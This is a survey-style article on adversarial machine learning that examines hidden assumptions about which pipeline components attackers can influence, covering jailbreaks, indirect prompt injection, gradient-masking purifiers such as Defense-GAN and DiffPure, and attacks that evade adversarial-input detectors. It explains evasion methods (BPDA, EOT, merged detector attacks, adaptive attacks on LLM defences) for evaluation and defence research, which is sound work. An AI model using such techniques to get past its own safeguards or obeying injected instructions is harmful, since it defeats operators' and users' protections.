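# Hidden assumptions about which parts of a machine-learning pipeline attackers cannot influence

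## What it means for an attacker to influence a component

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Many proposed defences leave the model unchanged and add a component around it, such as a step that cleans up an image before classification or a second model that rewords a prompt. Such a defence helps only if the added component is harder for an attacker to steer than the original model, which designers often assume without testing.

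A pipeline is the whole deployed system, including the model and every step that prepares or checks its input or handles its output. It is a chain of functions. Someone submits an input x, a rewriter g turns it into g(x), the model f produces f(g(x)), and a detector d either blocks the result or lets it through. The detector may take as input x, g(x), the model's output, or some combination, which determines what an attacker has to change to get past it. A model on its own is the special case where g(x) = x and the detector passes everything.

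### Three attacks, and what the attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write the usual constraint as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is a natural input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of distance and ε the largest distance allowed. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. One common definition measures robustness under the worst permitted change, as the average over inputs of max L(f(x′), y), where f is the model, L its loss and y the correct label. Because the maximum is taken inside the average, the attacker can choose the worst x′ for each input separately. If the defender adds a rewriter g that processes inputs before the model does, the attacker maximises L(f(g(x′)), y) instead. Evaluators usually can't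 compute this maximum exactly, so they approximate it by running attacks, and a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user may type anything, so the attack isn't limited to small changes to an input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort the manual methods into two families. One exploits conflicts between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The other puts a request into a form that the model can still process but that its safety training did not cover. Automated methods search for prompts that work, sometimes using a second language model.

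In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads, to turn the model against the user's task. The attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. For example, an assistant that reads email may read a message telling it to forward other mail to a stranger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks from injections by whose intent the attacker defeats, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct injection by the user, and attribute it to language models taking data and instructions through one channel. In the notation above, x has a part written by the user and a part written by the attacker, who can vary only the latter.

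Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and a grey-box attacker knows part of the system, for example the model's architecture but not its parameters. For language models, Nasr and colleagues split the black-box case according to whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or just the finished text. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) divides knowledge further into architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, test-time randomness and query access. It recommends that any convincing threat model grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. An attacker's knowledge can also vary between parts of a pipeline. If an operator runs a publicly downloadable f behind a private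 d, the attacker has white-box access to f and black-box access to d.

### Independence and the reachable set

Let X be the set of inputs the attacker may submit. The rewriter g is attacker-independent if g(x) is the same for every x in X.

The definition follows an earlier idea in computer security, noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that one party is noninterfering with another if no action by the first can influence the outputs that the second later sees. The formal test runs a machine on a sequence of actions, runs it again with all of the first party's actions deleted, and compares what the second party observes. The system is secure only if the two observations agree for every possible sequence.

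Hardly any useful rewriter is strictly attacker-independent, because such a rewriter would return the same output for every request, and that output would contain no information about what was asked. A paraphraser, for example, has to return different text for a question about bread than for a question about tax, or the model behind it could answer neither. A strictly attacker-independent detector would have to block everything or pass everything. The components that do qualify never read the input, such as a set of instructions fixed before deployment. A designer who says an attacker cannot influence a working rewriter must therefore mean something weaker than independence.

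The designer needs a claim about the reachable set, R = {g(x) : x in X}, which contains every output the attacker can get g to produce. Let B be the set of intermediate inputs on which f fails. Without a detector, the pipeline is safe exactly when R and B have no members in common. With a detector d, an attack needs a member of both sets that d also lets through. Independence is the special case in which R has a single member, so one test is enough to check whether the pipeline is safe. Independence does not guarantee safety, since that member could be in B, and a pipeline can be safe without it. For example, a rewriter with a billion possible outputs is safe if none of them are in B. This is hard to show for text or images, because nobody can list R.

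A toy case shows how an evaluation can go wrong. Suppose the attacker may submit any of 1,000 inputs, and a deterministic rewriter maps 40 of them to outputs on which the model fails. An evaluator submits an attack written for the bare model. The attack depends on exact wording, which the rewriter changes, so it fails. Two hundred more attacks of the same kind fail for the same reason, and the evaluator records an attack success rate of zero, even though 40 of the available inputs would make the model fail.

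Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the system draws inputs at random. Each try succeeds with probability 40/1,000, or 4%, so the first success takes 25 tries on average, and 100 tries give about a 98% chance of at least one. An attacker with a copy of g can do better by privately running all 1,000 inputs through it and submitting one of the 40 that succeed. The rewriter and the model are the same in both cases as in the evaluator's test. The evaluator saw no successes in 200 attacks because of how the inputs were chosen. Had they been drawn at random, the chance of seeing no success would have been below one in 3,000.

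Random testing is still not enough, because failures can be much rarer than 4%. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately, guided by whatever signal the system gives off, may still find it. Against such an attacker, whether R and B overlap at all matters much more than how large the overlap is.

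### Four kinds of influence

An attacker can affect what a component does in several ways, and defences often close one of them while leaving the rest open.

The simplest way for an attacker to influence a component is to supply its input, for example by typing a prompt that a paraphraser will rewrite or altering an image that another component will clean.

An attacker has indirect influence over a component when they can affect it through another component without writing to it directly. For example, a detector that reads only the model's output may never receive anything the attacker wrote, but that output is f(g(x)), which varies with x, so the attacker can still affect the detector.

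Knowing how g works tells the attacker which x to submit, which in the toy case cut the number of tries from 25 to one, but it does not change g or add any members to R. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that when attackers cannot modify a system's data, code or parameters, access to them may still be crucial to mounting a stronger attack.

The attacker may also have shaped the data the component learned from. This changes the function, so R and B are no longer fixed when the attack begins. An attacker may need little access to do this. Publishers of large training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the expired or available domains on such a list and put new material there.

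Careless wording hides indirect influence most easily. For example, *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt reconstructed from the model's response as "not directly manipulated by the attacker". This is accurate only because of the word "directly". If a component h reads the output of a model f on the attacker's input x, then h produces h(f(x)), which is as much a function of x as f(x) is.

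Rushby treats the same distinction formally, using the example of an encryption controller. Plain messages arrive on the controller's red side and leave, encrypted, on its black side. Message bodies pass through an encryption unit, while headers go around it through a bypass because network switches have to read them. The security policy forbids any direct flow from red to black, yet red necessarily interferes with black because the controller's purpose is to carry messages between them. The policy restricts the route that influence may take but not what is sent along it. Rushby remarks that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. The intermediary in the controller is at least a device built to be trustworthy, whereas in many machine-learning pipelines it is f, the model that the attacker already knows how to fool.

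An intermediate step can, however, make an attack harder. A function cannot have more distinct outputs than inputs, so h(f(x)) takes at most as many values as f(x), and an intermediate step may well remove the fine detail on which an attack depends. The reachable set is therefore likely to be smaller, but it can still contain a member of B.

### What to assume about the adversary

Cryptographers settled long ago how much knowledge a defender should assume an attacker has. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

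Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Real codebreakers often do not know it, but Shannon considered the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because one must expect any system to be found out eventually. Game theory makes the same assumption about an opponent's knowledge of one's strategy.

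On this view, a cipher is protected because it is a family of transformations and the enemy does not know which one the key selects, even though they know the family and the probability of each key. Shannon observes that a family with only one member provides no secrecy, because the codebreaker can apply the inverse. A fixed, deterministic rewriter resembles that case, except that the attacker does not need to invert it. They can run it on many candidates and keep those whose rewritten versions are in B.

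Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. They accept fresh randomness at each use if the attacker knows its distribution, but not a single random vector added to every output, because anyone who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the observed output to recover the vector.

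Extraction by queries requires a further distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries. An oblivious adversary commits to all its inputs before seeing any result of the system's random choices, while an adaptive adversary chooses each input based on earlier outputs. The terms come from the theory of algorithms, where some proofs hold only against oblivious adversaries. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) notes that most randomised streaming algorithms, which process long sequences of data in little memory, have guarantees only for inputs fixed in advance. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) models the harder, adaptive case as a two-player game in which each of the adversary's moves may depend on all earlier moves and responses.

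*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a guarantee fails. An algorithm estimates the squared length of a vector x, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. It draws a vector s of random signs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding sign, adds the results and squares the total. The cross terms cancel on average over the random choice of s, so the expected estimate is exactly right. This argument assumes that s is independent of x. If x has 100 entries, each +1 or −1, and their signs happen to match those of s, the squared length is 100 but the algorithm returns 100², or 10,000.

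An adaptive adversary can arrange that match without changing s. Suppose the attacker may submit vectors one at a time and read each estimate. A vector with 1s in its first two places and zeros elsewhere gives 4 if the first two signs agree and 0 if they differ. Ninety-nine such queries, pairing the first place with each of the others, reveal all of s up to an overall flip, which doesn't matter because the estimate is squared. The attacker then submits the recovered vector as the hundredth query and produces the hundredfold error. The algorithm drew the random signs independently of the input, but an attacker who can read the outputs can make later inputs depend on those signs.

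According to *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, deterministic algorithms avoid this problem because they are guaranteed to be correct on every possible input. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so making a neural rewriter deterministic does not give it this protection. It also makes the attacker's work easier, because they no longer have to average over the rewriter's randomness.

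In machine-learning security, "adaptive" has a slightly different sense. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence with knowledge of how it works, whether or not it proceeds query by query. A static attack is prepared in advance and does not change in response to the defence. A static attacker is weaker than an oblivious adversary, who knows the algorithm's code and lacks only the outcome of its coin flips. In the toy case an oblivious adversary would win on the first try, because there are no coin flips and the code is enough to find the 40 inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, which does not show whether the defence will withstand later attacks. Success rates can differ greatly between static and adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defences with adaptive attacks,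 most of them at success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

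## Rebuilding images before they are classified

Purification tries to remove adversarial changes from an image x by rebuilding it with a generative model g before classification. The pipeline returns f(g(x)), where f is the classifier. Designers can add g to a classifier they have already trained, and they don't need to predict which attack it will face. The best-known versions all had high reported accuracy under attack, then much lower accuracy once somebody worked out how to attack through g.

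Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids. Researchers call this part the data manifold. The reasoning behind purification is that an adversarial change pushes an image off the manifold, and a model that has learned only natural images can pull it back.

### Four ways to rebuild an image

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, uses an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into an internal code and the code back into an image. The autoencoder learns to reproduce clean images by training on them. At test time, the image passes through the autoencoder once and the result goes to the classifier. MagNet can also choose at random from several autoencoders for each input.

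Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the single pass with a search. Their generator G comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. G turns a short vector z into an image. To rebuild x, Defense-GAN starts from a random z, measures the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖², and adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce it. In the main experiments it did this for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. It then gives the closest match, G(z*), to the classifier. The submitted image only sets the target of the search and never reaches the classifier itself. (The distance that remains can also serve as an alarm, since a poor match suggests tampering.)

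PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues (2018), uses a PixelCNN, a model that assigns a probability to each pixel value given the pixels before it. PixelDefend starts from the submitted image and greedily chooses more probable pixel values while staying within a distance ε of that image. The result approximates the most probable image within that distance.

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from images. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe its two stages. It first mixes the input with random noise:

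x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, and α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise grows. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, each of which calls the network again. The added noise must be strong enough to wipe out the attacker's change without also destroying the content of the picture.

All four methods assume that the rebuilt image keeps the content and loses the attacker's change. This protects the classifier only if the generative model cannot reproduce the change and the classifier is right about every image the model can produce from a permitted input. In tests by Samangouei and colleagues, the generator began to copy the adversarial noise as well as the digit when the search ran for too many steps, so accuracy under attack fell.

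Defenses that alter the image without a generative model take less compute but rely on the same assumption. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and random resizing or cropping shifts the pixels. Defenders hope that the attack depends on the detail or pixel positions these changes disrupt. Paraphrasing a prompt is the equivalent defense for text.

### Why the early attacks failed

White-box attackers usually find adversarial examples by following a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the classifier's loss rises. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

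x ← Π(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

where L is the loss, η is a step size, and Π brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. With a rewriter in front of the classifier, the chain rule gives

derivative of f(g(x)) = f′(g(x)) · g′(x)

The factor f′(g(x)) is as easy to compute as it was before, so any difficulty comes from g′(x).

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes three ways g′(x) can be useless to an attacker. A rewriter that rounds or makes discrete choices has a derivative that is zero or does not exist. A randomised rewriter has a different derivative on every draw, so a step computed for one draw may do nothing on the next. A rewriter that runs a long loop multiplies together one derivative per pass, and the product tends to vanish or explode. If each of 200 passes scaled the gradient by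 0.9, less than a billionth of it would be left. In all three cases the pipeline still fails on the same images, but the gradient no longer helps the attacker find them.

Samangouei and colleagues argued that Defense-GAN resists gradient-based attacks because the attacker has to carry the gradient back through every step of the search. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they reported accuracies of 92% to 99% under white-box attack, depending on the classifier and the attack. MagNet, whose autoencoder lets the gradient through easily, scored 2% to 19% in the same tests. For one classifier, Defense-GAN's accuracy under a simple attack rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. Samangouei and colleagues interpreted this to mean that more steps give more robustness, but a longer search that only damaged the gradient further would produce the same numbers.

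There was a sign that the gradient was the explanation. Athalye and colleagues note that one of the attacks had no limit on how far it could alter an image, yet it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attacker with no limit can simply replace a 3 with a 7, so a working attack would have succeeded every time. (Evaluators now use this as one of several standard warning signs.)

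### Attacking without a usable gradient

The remedy for a missing derivative is backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A purifier is meant to return something close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. The attacker therefore runs g normally on the way forward and treats it as the identity on the way back:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

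A one-pixel example shows why this works. Suppose g rounds its input to the nearest 0.25, and the classifier computes a score s(z) = 2 − 3z, where a positive score means the right class. The input x = 0.60 rounds to z = 0.50 and scores 0.5. Small changes to x leave z at 0.50, so the true gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction in which to move x. BPDA ignores the rounding and gives −3, the slope of s, so increasing x should lower the score. Moving x to 0.65 crosses the rounding boundary at 0.625, which changes z to 0.75 and s to −0.25, and the pipeline misclassifies the input.

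The approximation got the size of the effect wrong. A slope of −3 predicts a fall of 0.15 for a move of 0.05, but the actual fall was 0.75. If x had moved only to 0.62, the score would not have changed. An attack can still work despite such errors if it takes many steps and the direction is right on average, although it may need more steps than with an exact gradient.

If no identity-like function approximates g well, the attacker can substitute another smooth function that resembles g, but only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, presumably because the attack then targets a different system from the one in use.

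For a randomised rewriter the remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, the attacker optimises the average outcome:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from k random draws. Suppose a pixel's gradient is −3 on 60% of draws and +2 on the other 40%. A single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time, but the average is −1, and with enough draws the estimate will almost always have the right sign. The attacker has to know the distribution of the randomness but not which draw the defender will use. When a rewriter is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two methods.

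### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers concerned white-box attackers, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks kept to the limits each paper set for the attacker, and they circumvented six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially. In the table, CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of full-size photographs.

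| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel into a row of on/off values) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG, cropping, patching from clean images and others) | ImageNet | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (randomly switches off neurons) | CIFAR-10 | tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
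| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a measure for telling adversarial images apart) | CIFAR-10 | not proposed as a defence | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92–99% | 55% |

The other two papers used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and their claims held up. Neither defense puts a component in front of the classifier.

Random resizing is a case of a designer misjudging what an attacker can do. The defence scales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size below 331 pixels and pads it at a random position to reach 331, which allows about 12,500 patterns. Its designers tested an attack on a small fixed group of these patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. EOT draws a fresh sample of patterns at each step and optimises the average, so it does not need to go through them all. Athalye and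 colleagues made the classifier output a label they chose for every test image, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws.

PixelDefend's designers had likewise dismissed an attack on the whole pipeline, because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoids both problems because it never differentiates through the purifier. Under this attack, a classifier that scores 95% on clean images was 9% accurate.

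Defense-GAN took longer to break because its search for a matching generator output is imprecise. Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs by minimising ‖G(z) − x‖² plus a penalty for correct classification. This needs a gradient through G only once, and none through the search. They found an adversarial version of every image, and the average change needed was only 1.46 times what an unprotected classifier required. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image untouched, since it already lies on the generator's manifold, and would then misclassify it. The real Defense-GAN returned a nearby image instead, which undid the attack. BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time, which gives the 55% in the table.

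Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) reported a more successful attack in a later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They also searched among the generator's outputs, but kept only candidates that fooled the classifier on average when displaced by a small, fixed distance in random directions. An image chosen this way tolerates the imprecision of the defense's search. Accuracy fell to 3% with the same limit on the attacker's changes, and to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers had recommended. The assumption that a generator of natural digits cannot produce an adversarial one was therefore false, but an accident of the implementation had hidden this.

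Simple transformations still appear as defences in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests them on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but an adaptive attack using BPDA cut it to 8.3%. With added Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, even though the adaptive attack averaged over only two draws of noise per step. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both drops are much larger than the margin of error.

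### DiffPure under better attacks

DiffPure looked stronger than its predecessors partly because the paper attempted a full white-box attack. Computing an exact gradient through a long chain of denoising steps ordinarily takes a lot of memory, because the computer must store the intermediate results of every step at once. DiffPure instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. Using this method to run AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, DiffPure reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The CIFAR-10 figures below use the same limit unless stated otherwise.

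Lee and Kim pointed out that the adjoint method is exact in theory but depends in practice on the quality of a numerical solver. They instead computed gradients through a shortened version of the process, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps and so fits in memory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. They also re-tested SODEF, a non-diffusion method added on top of a classifier that is already fairly robust. With exact gradients, the combination scored 49.28%, lower than the 53.69% for the classifier alone, because the added component gave the attacker something else to exploit.

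BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, far above the 46.84% it kept under a better attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains the difference by how much purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave them almost unchanged, so treating the purifier as the identity is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, so the same approximation gives a gradient that points in the wrong direction. An attack adapted to one defence can therefore be weak against another. *PurSAMERE* (2026) still uses BPDA. It proposes a new purifier with no effective randomness and gives the attacker full knowledge of it, but estimates the gradient with BPDA and relies on up to 200 steps to make the attack strong. Extra steps average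 out small errors but do not correct a consistently wrong direction, so the reported accuracies are upper limits.

Checkpointing made exact gradients practical. The attacker stores only the image at each denoising step and recomputes the network's intermediate values one step at a time during the backward pass. *ADBM* (2024) used this method and measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 45.83%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, obtained about 42%, averaging the pipeline's predictions over 50 purifications of each image. On ImageNet, where the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255, they measured 22% and 34% for two classifiers, compared with 41% and 44% in DiffPure's own evaluation.

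Evaluation errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack built for diffusion purifiers, reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran its adversarial images through fresh purifications, the classifier got 61.57% of them right. An attack overstates its success if it stops at the first random draw on which it succeeds and counts that as a success overall, because it may well fail on the next draw.

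The measured robustness of a random defence therefore depends on how successes are counted. Suppose a purified image is misclassified on 10% of draws. A single test will usually record it as safe, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) made this objection to testing each image only once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured how much it matters, after correcting several faults in earlier checkpointing code, including a rounding error that made the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. DiffPure scored 48.05% with a single purification, 39.45% with a majority vote over ten, and 17.19% when an image counted as safe only if all ten purifications were classified correctly.

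The relevant figure depends on the deployment. The 17% figure applies to a spam filter that lets senders try as often as they like. An operator who takes a majority vote gets roughly 40%, but this takes ten times as much computation for every image, including legitimate ones.

Kassis and colleagues also prove that the distribution of purified images depends on the input, so an attacker who follows the gradient can shift it. They word the theorem more strongly, claiming that an attack with accurate gradients changes the purifier's behaviour and makes it generate adversarial images, but the network's weights stay fixed throughout. The proven result holds for any rewriter that is not attacker-independent. It is still a useful correction to papers that treated diffusion as a fixed filter that attackers could try to evade but not influence.

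Their most striking case is MimicDiffusion, a purifier that gives the attacker's image a smaller role than DiffPure does. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the submitted image only to guide each denoising step towards a similar picture. The original evaluation reported accuracies above 92% under adaptive attack. But the guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a second time to trace its effect, and standard software does not do this by default. That evaluation had in effect cut the only gradient path from input to output, which made the input appear to have little effect. With the path restored, accuracy was 2.73% to 4.3% when every purified copy had to be classified correctly and 26% to 28% by majority vote, which is worse than DiffPure.

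### Robustness apart from the cost of attack

Athalye and colleagues write that a defence does not become more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra time and effort may deter a casual attacker, but attacks get faster as hardware and methods improve, and once one person has written the attack code, others can reuse it. Much of the protection that purification seemed to offer was only this extra time and effort.

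The extreme example is a purifier that uses an energy-based model, which assigns every image a score for how natural it looks. The defence moves the input towards better scores in 1,500 small random steps. Ordinary differentiation ran out of memory after 150 steps, so earlier evaluators had relied on BPDA and measured 54.9% accuracy under attack. Du and colleagues used checkpointing, which kept memory use constant but roughly doubled the running time, and accuracy fell to 6.08%. Nearly all the apparent robustness had come from the difficulty of computing the exact gradient. A full attack on purifiers of this length can still take days, but it is feasible for a research group.

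DiffPure's long chain of steps also seems to have protected it partly by making gradients hard to compute. *DiffAttack* observes that purifiers with a short diffusion process are easier to attack because their gradients are easier to compute. *ADBM* shows that the number of denoising steps matters little once gradients are exact. With a denoising rule that adds no further noise, accuracy under attack was 41.21% for 100 steps and 41.41% for a single step.

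Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, isolated the effect of randomness by fixing the noise, so that the attacker used the same noise the defence would draw at test time. For a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% against plain PGD with fresh noise, 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws, and 23.7% with the noise fixed. On ImageNet, under BPDA, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. They regard only the fixed-noise figures as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to masked gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) likewise concludes that these purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove the attacker's change.

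That may be too strict. A deployed system can draw new noise every time, which Kerckhoffs's principle permits, and an attacker with one attempt faces a harder problem than one who can foresee the noise. But the 59.3% is well above the 42% to 46% that DiffPure keeps under stronger averaging attacks, so part of the gap must come from a weak attack. The 23.7% is best understood as what the purifier would retain if its randomness gave no protection, and the protection that randomness adds shrinks whenever an attacker can resubmit.

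Liu and Wei also tested whether purification restores the original image, and found that it moves attacked images farther away. Their average distance from the clean originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. Most of that movement came from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei held the noise fixed, a cloud of slightly different inputs with a radius of 1.00 shrank to a radius of 0.24. Purification therefore helps by squeezing nearby inputs together, which leaves the attacker less room to reach a wrong answer. It helps more when it squeezes more. Differences shrank to 0.55 of their size at the lowest noise setting and 0.20 at the highest, while accuracy under a fixed-noise attack rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly concludes, from a different analysis, that purifiers mostly suppress or redirect the attacker's change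 and seldom reverse it.

DiffPure still keeps around 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of this size if the operator averages or votes over many purifications, whereas a standard classifier scores about zero. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training in 2018 with practically the same limit on attack size, and adversarial training does not require running a purifier on each image. The comparison is rough because the test images and attacks differ, but it gives little reason to think that rebuilding images protects a classifier better than adversarial training did several years earlier.

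Even the 40% holds only for attackers who limit how much they change each pixel, and a real attacker has no reason to. Kassis and colleagues replaced that limit with a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and spread their changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. Smooth changes survive added noise better than speckled ones. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. This result does not refute DiffPure's original claim, which concerned small changes to each pixel, but it matters more to anyone deploying DiffPure. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two standard diffusion purifiers and measured 0.0% accuracy for both. The purifier it proposes held up substantially better against the same attack.

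## Detectors for adversarial inputs, and the data they learn from

Many researchers who could not get classifiers to label adversarial images correctly tried to detect and reject them instead. Detection seems easier than purification or robust classification because a detector does not have to identify what the image shows.

Designers have tried several ways to detect adversarial inputs. A second network can learn to tell natural images from adversarial ones, using either the image or the classifier's hidden layers, which hold the intermediate values between input and output. A statistical test can check whether an input's pixels or hidden-layer values are unusual. Other detectors use reconstruction error, which Defense-GAN can also use to flag inputs. Another method uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons in the classifier, and runs the image through many times. If the label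 changes between runs, the image may be adversarial, because a natural image should get the same label every time.

Any of these detectors protects the pipeline only if attackers cannot craft an input that both fools the classifier and evades the detector. If the detector learned what counts as normal from data, its protection also depends on whether attackers could write to that data.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

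In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and targets only the classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how its designer trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. To simulate the limited-knowledge attacker, they split the training set in half, trained one copy of the system on each half, attacked the first copy, and checked whether the resulting images also fooled the second.

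Their attack looks for the smallest change that gives an image x a wrong label t of the attacker's choice. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ(x′) is the highest score the classifier gives any other class, minus its score for t. (The attack stops rewarding a lead for t beyond a set margin.) The constant c balances a small change against a successful one. Since this attack nearly always finds something, Carlini and Wagner measured protection mainly by the average distance ‖x′ − x‖ the attacker needed. A useful detector would force changes large enough for people to notice.

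To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, they merged the two into one model with an extra class. Suppose the classifier gives scores Z₁ to Z_N to its N classes, and the detector gives a score D(x) that is positive when it flags the image. The merged model keeps the N scores and adds one for the class "adversarial":

Z_{N+1}(x) = (1 + D(x)) · max Zᵢ(x)

Suppose three classes have scores 2, 5 and 3. If D is 0.4, the extra class scores 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins, so the merged model labels the image adversarial. If D is −0.2, the extra class scores 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the second class wins, as it would without a detector. This works as long as the highest ordinary score is positive. An attacker who wants the third class must now raise its score above those of the other two classes and the extra class. Any image that achieves this fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the attacker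 can find it with the same optimisation as before.

The table gives results for six of the ten detectors. Distances are averages, and the first figure in each pair is the distance needed without the detector.

| Detector | Images | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% detected | all attacks succeed; distance 2.05 → 2.26 |
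| Second network reading the image | MNIST | 98% detected | all attacks succeed; distance 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Second network reading hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | distance 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density of hidden-layer values | MNIST | effective | distance 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% detected | 98% of attacks succeed; distance 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST | 80% of attacks fail | distance unchanged |

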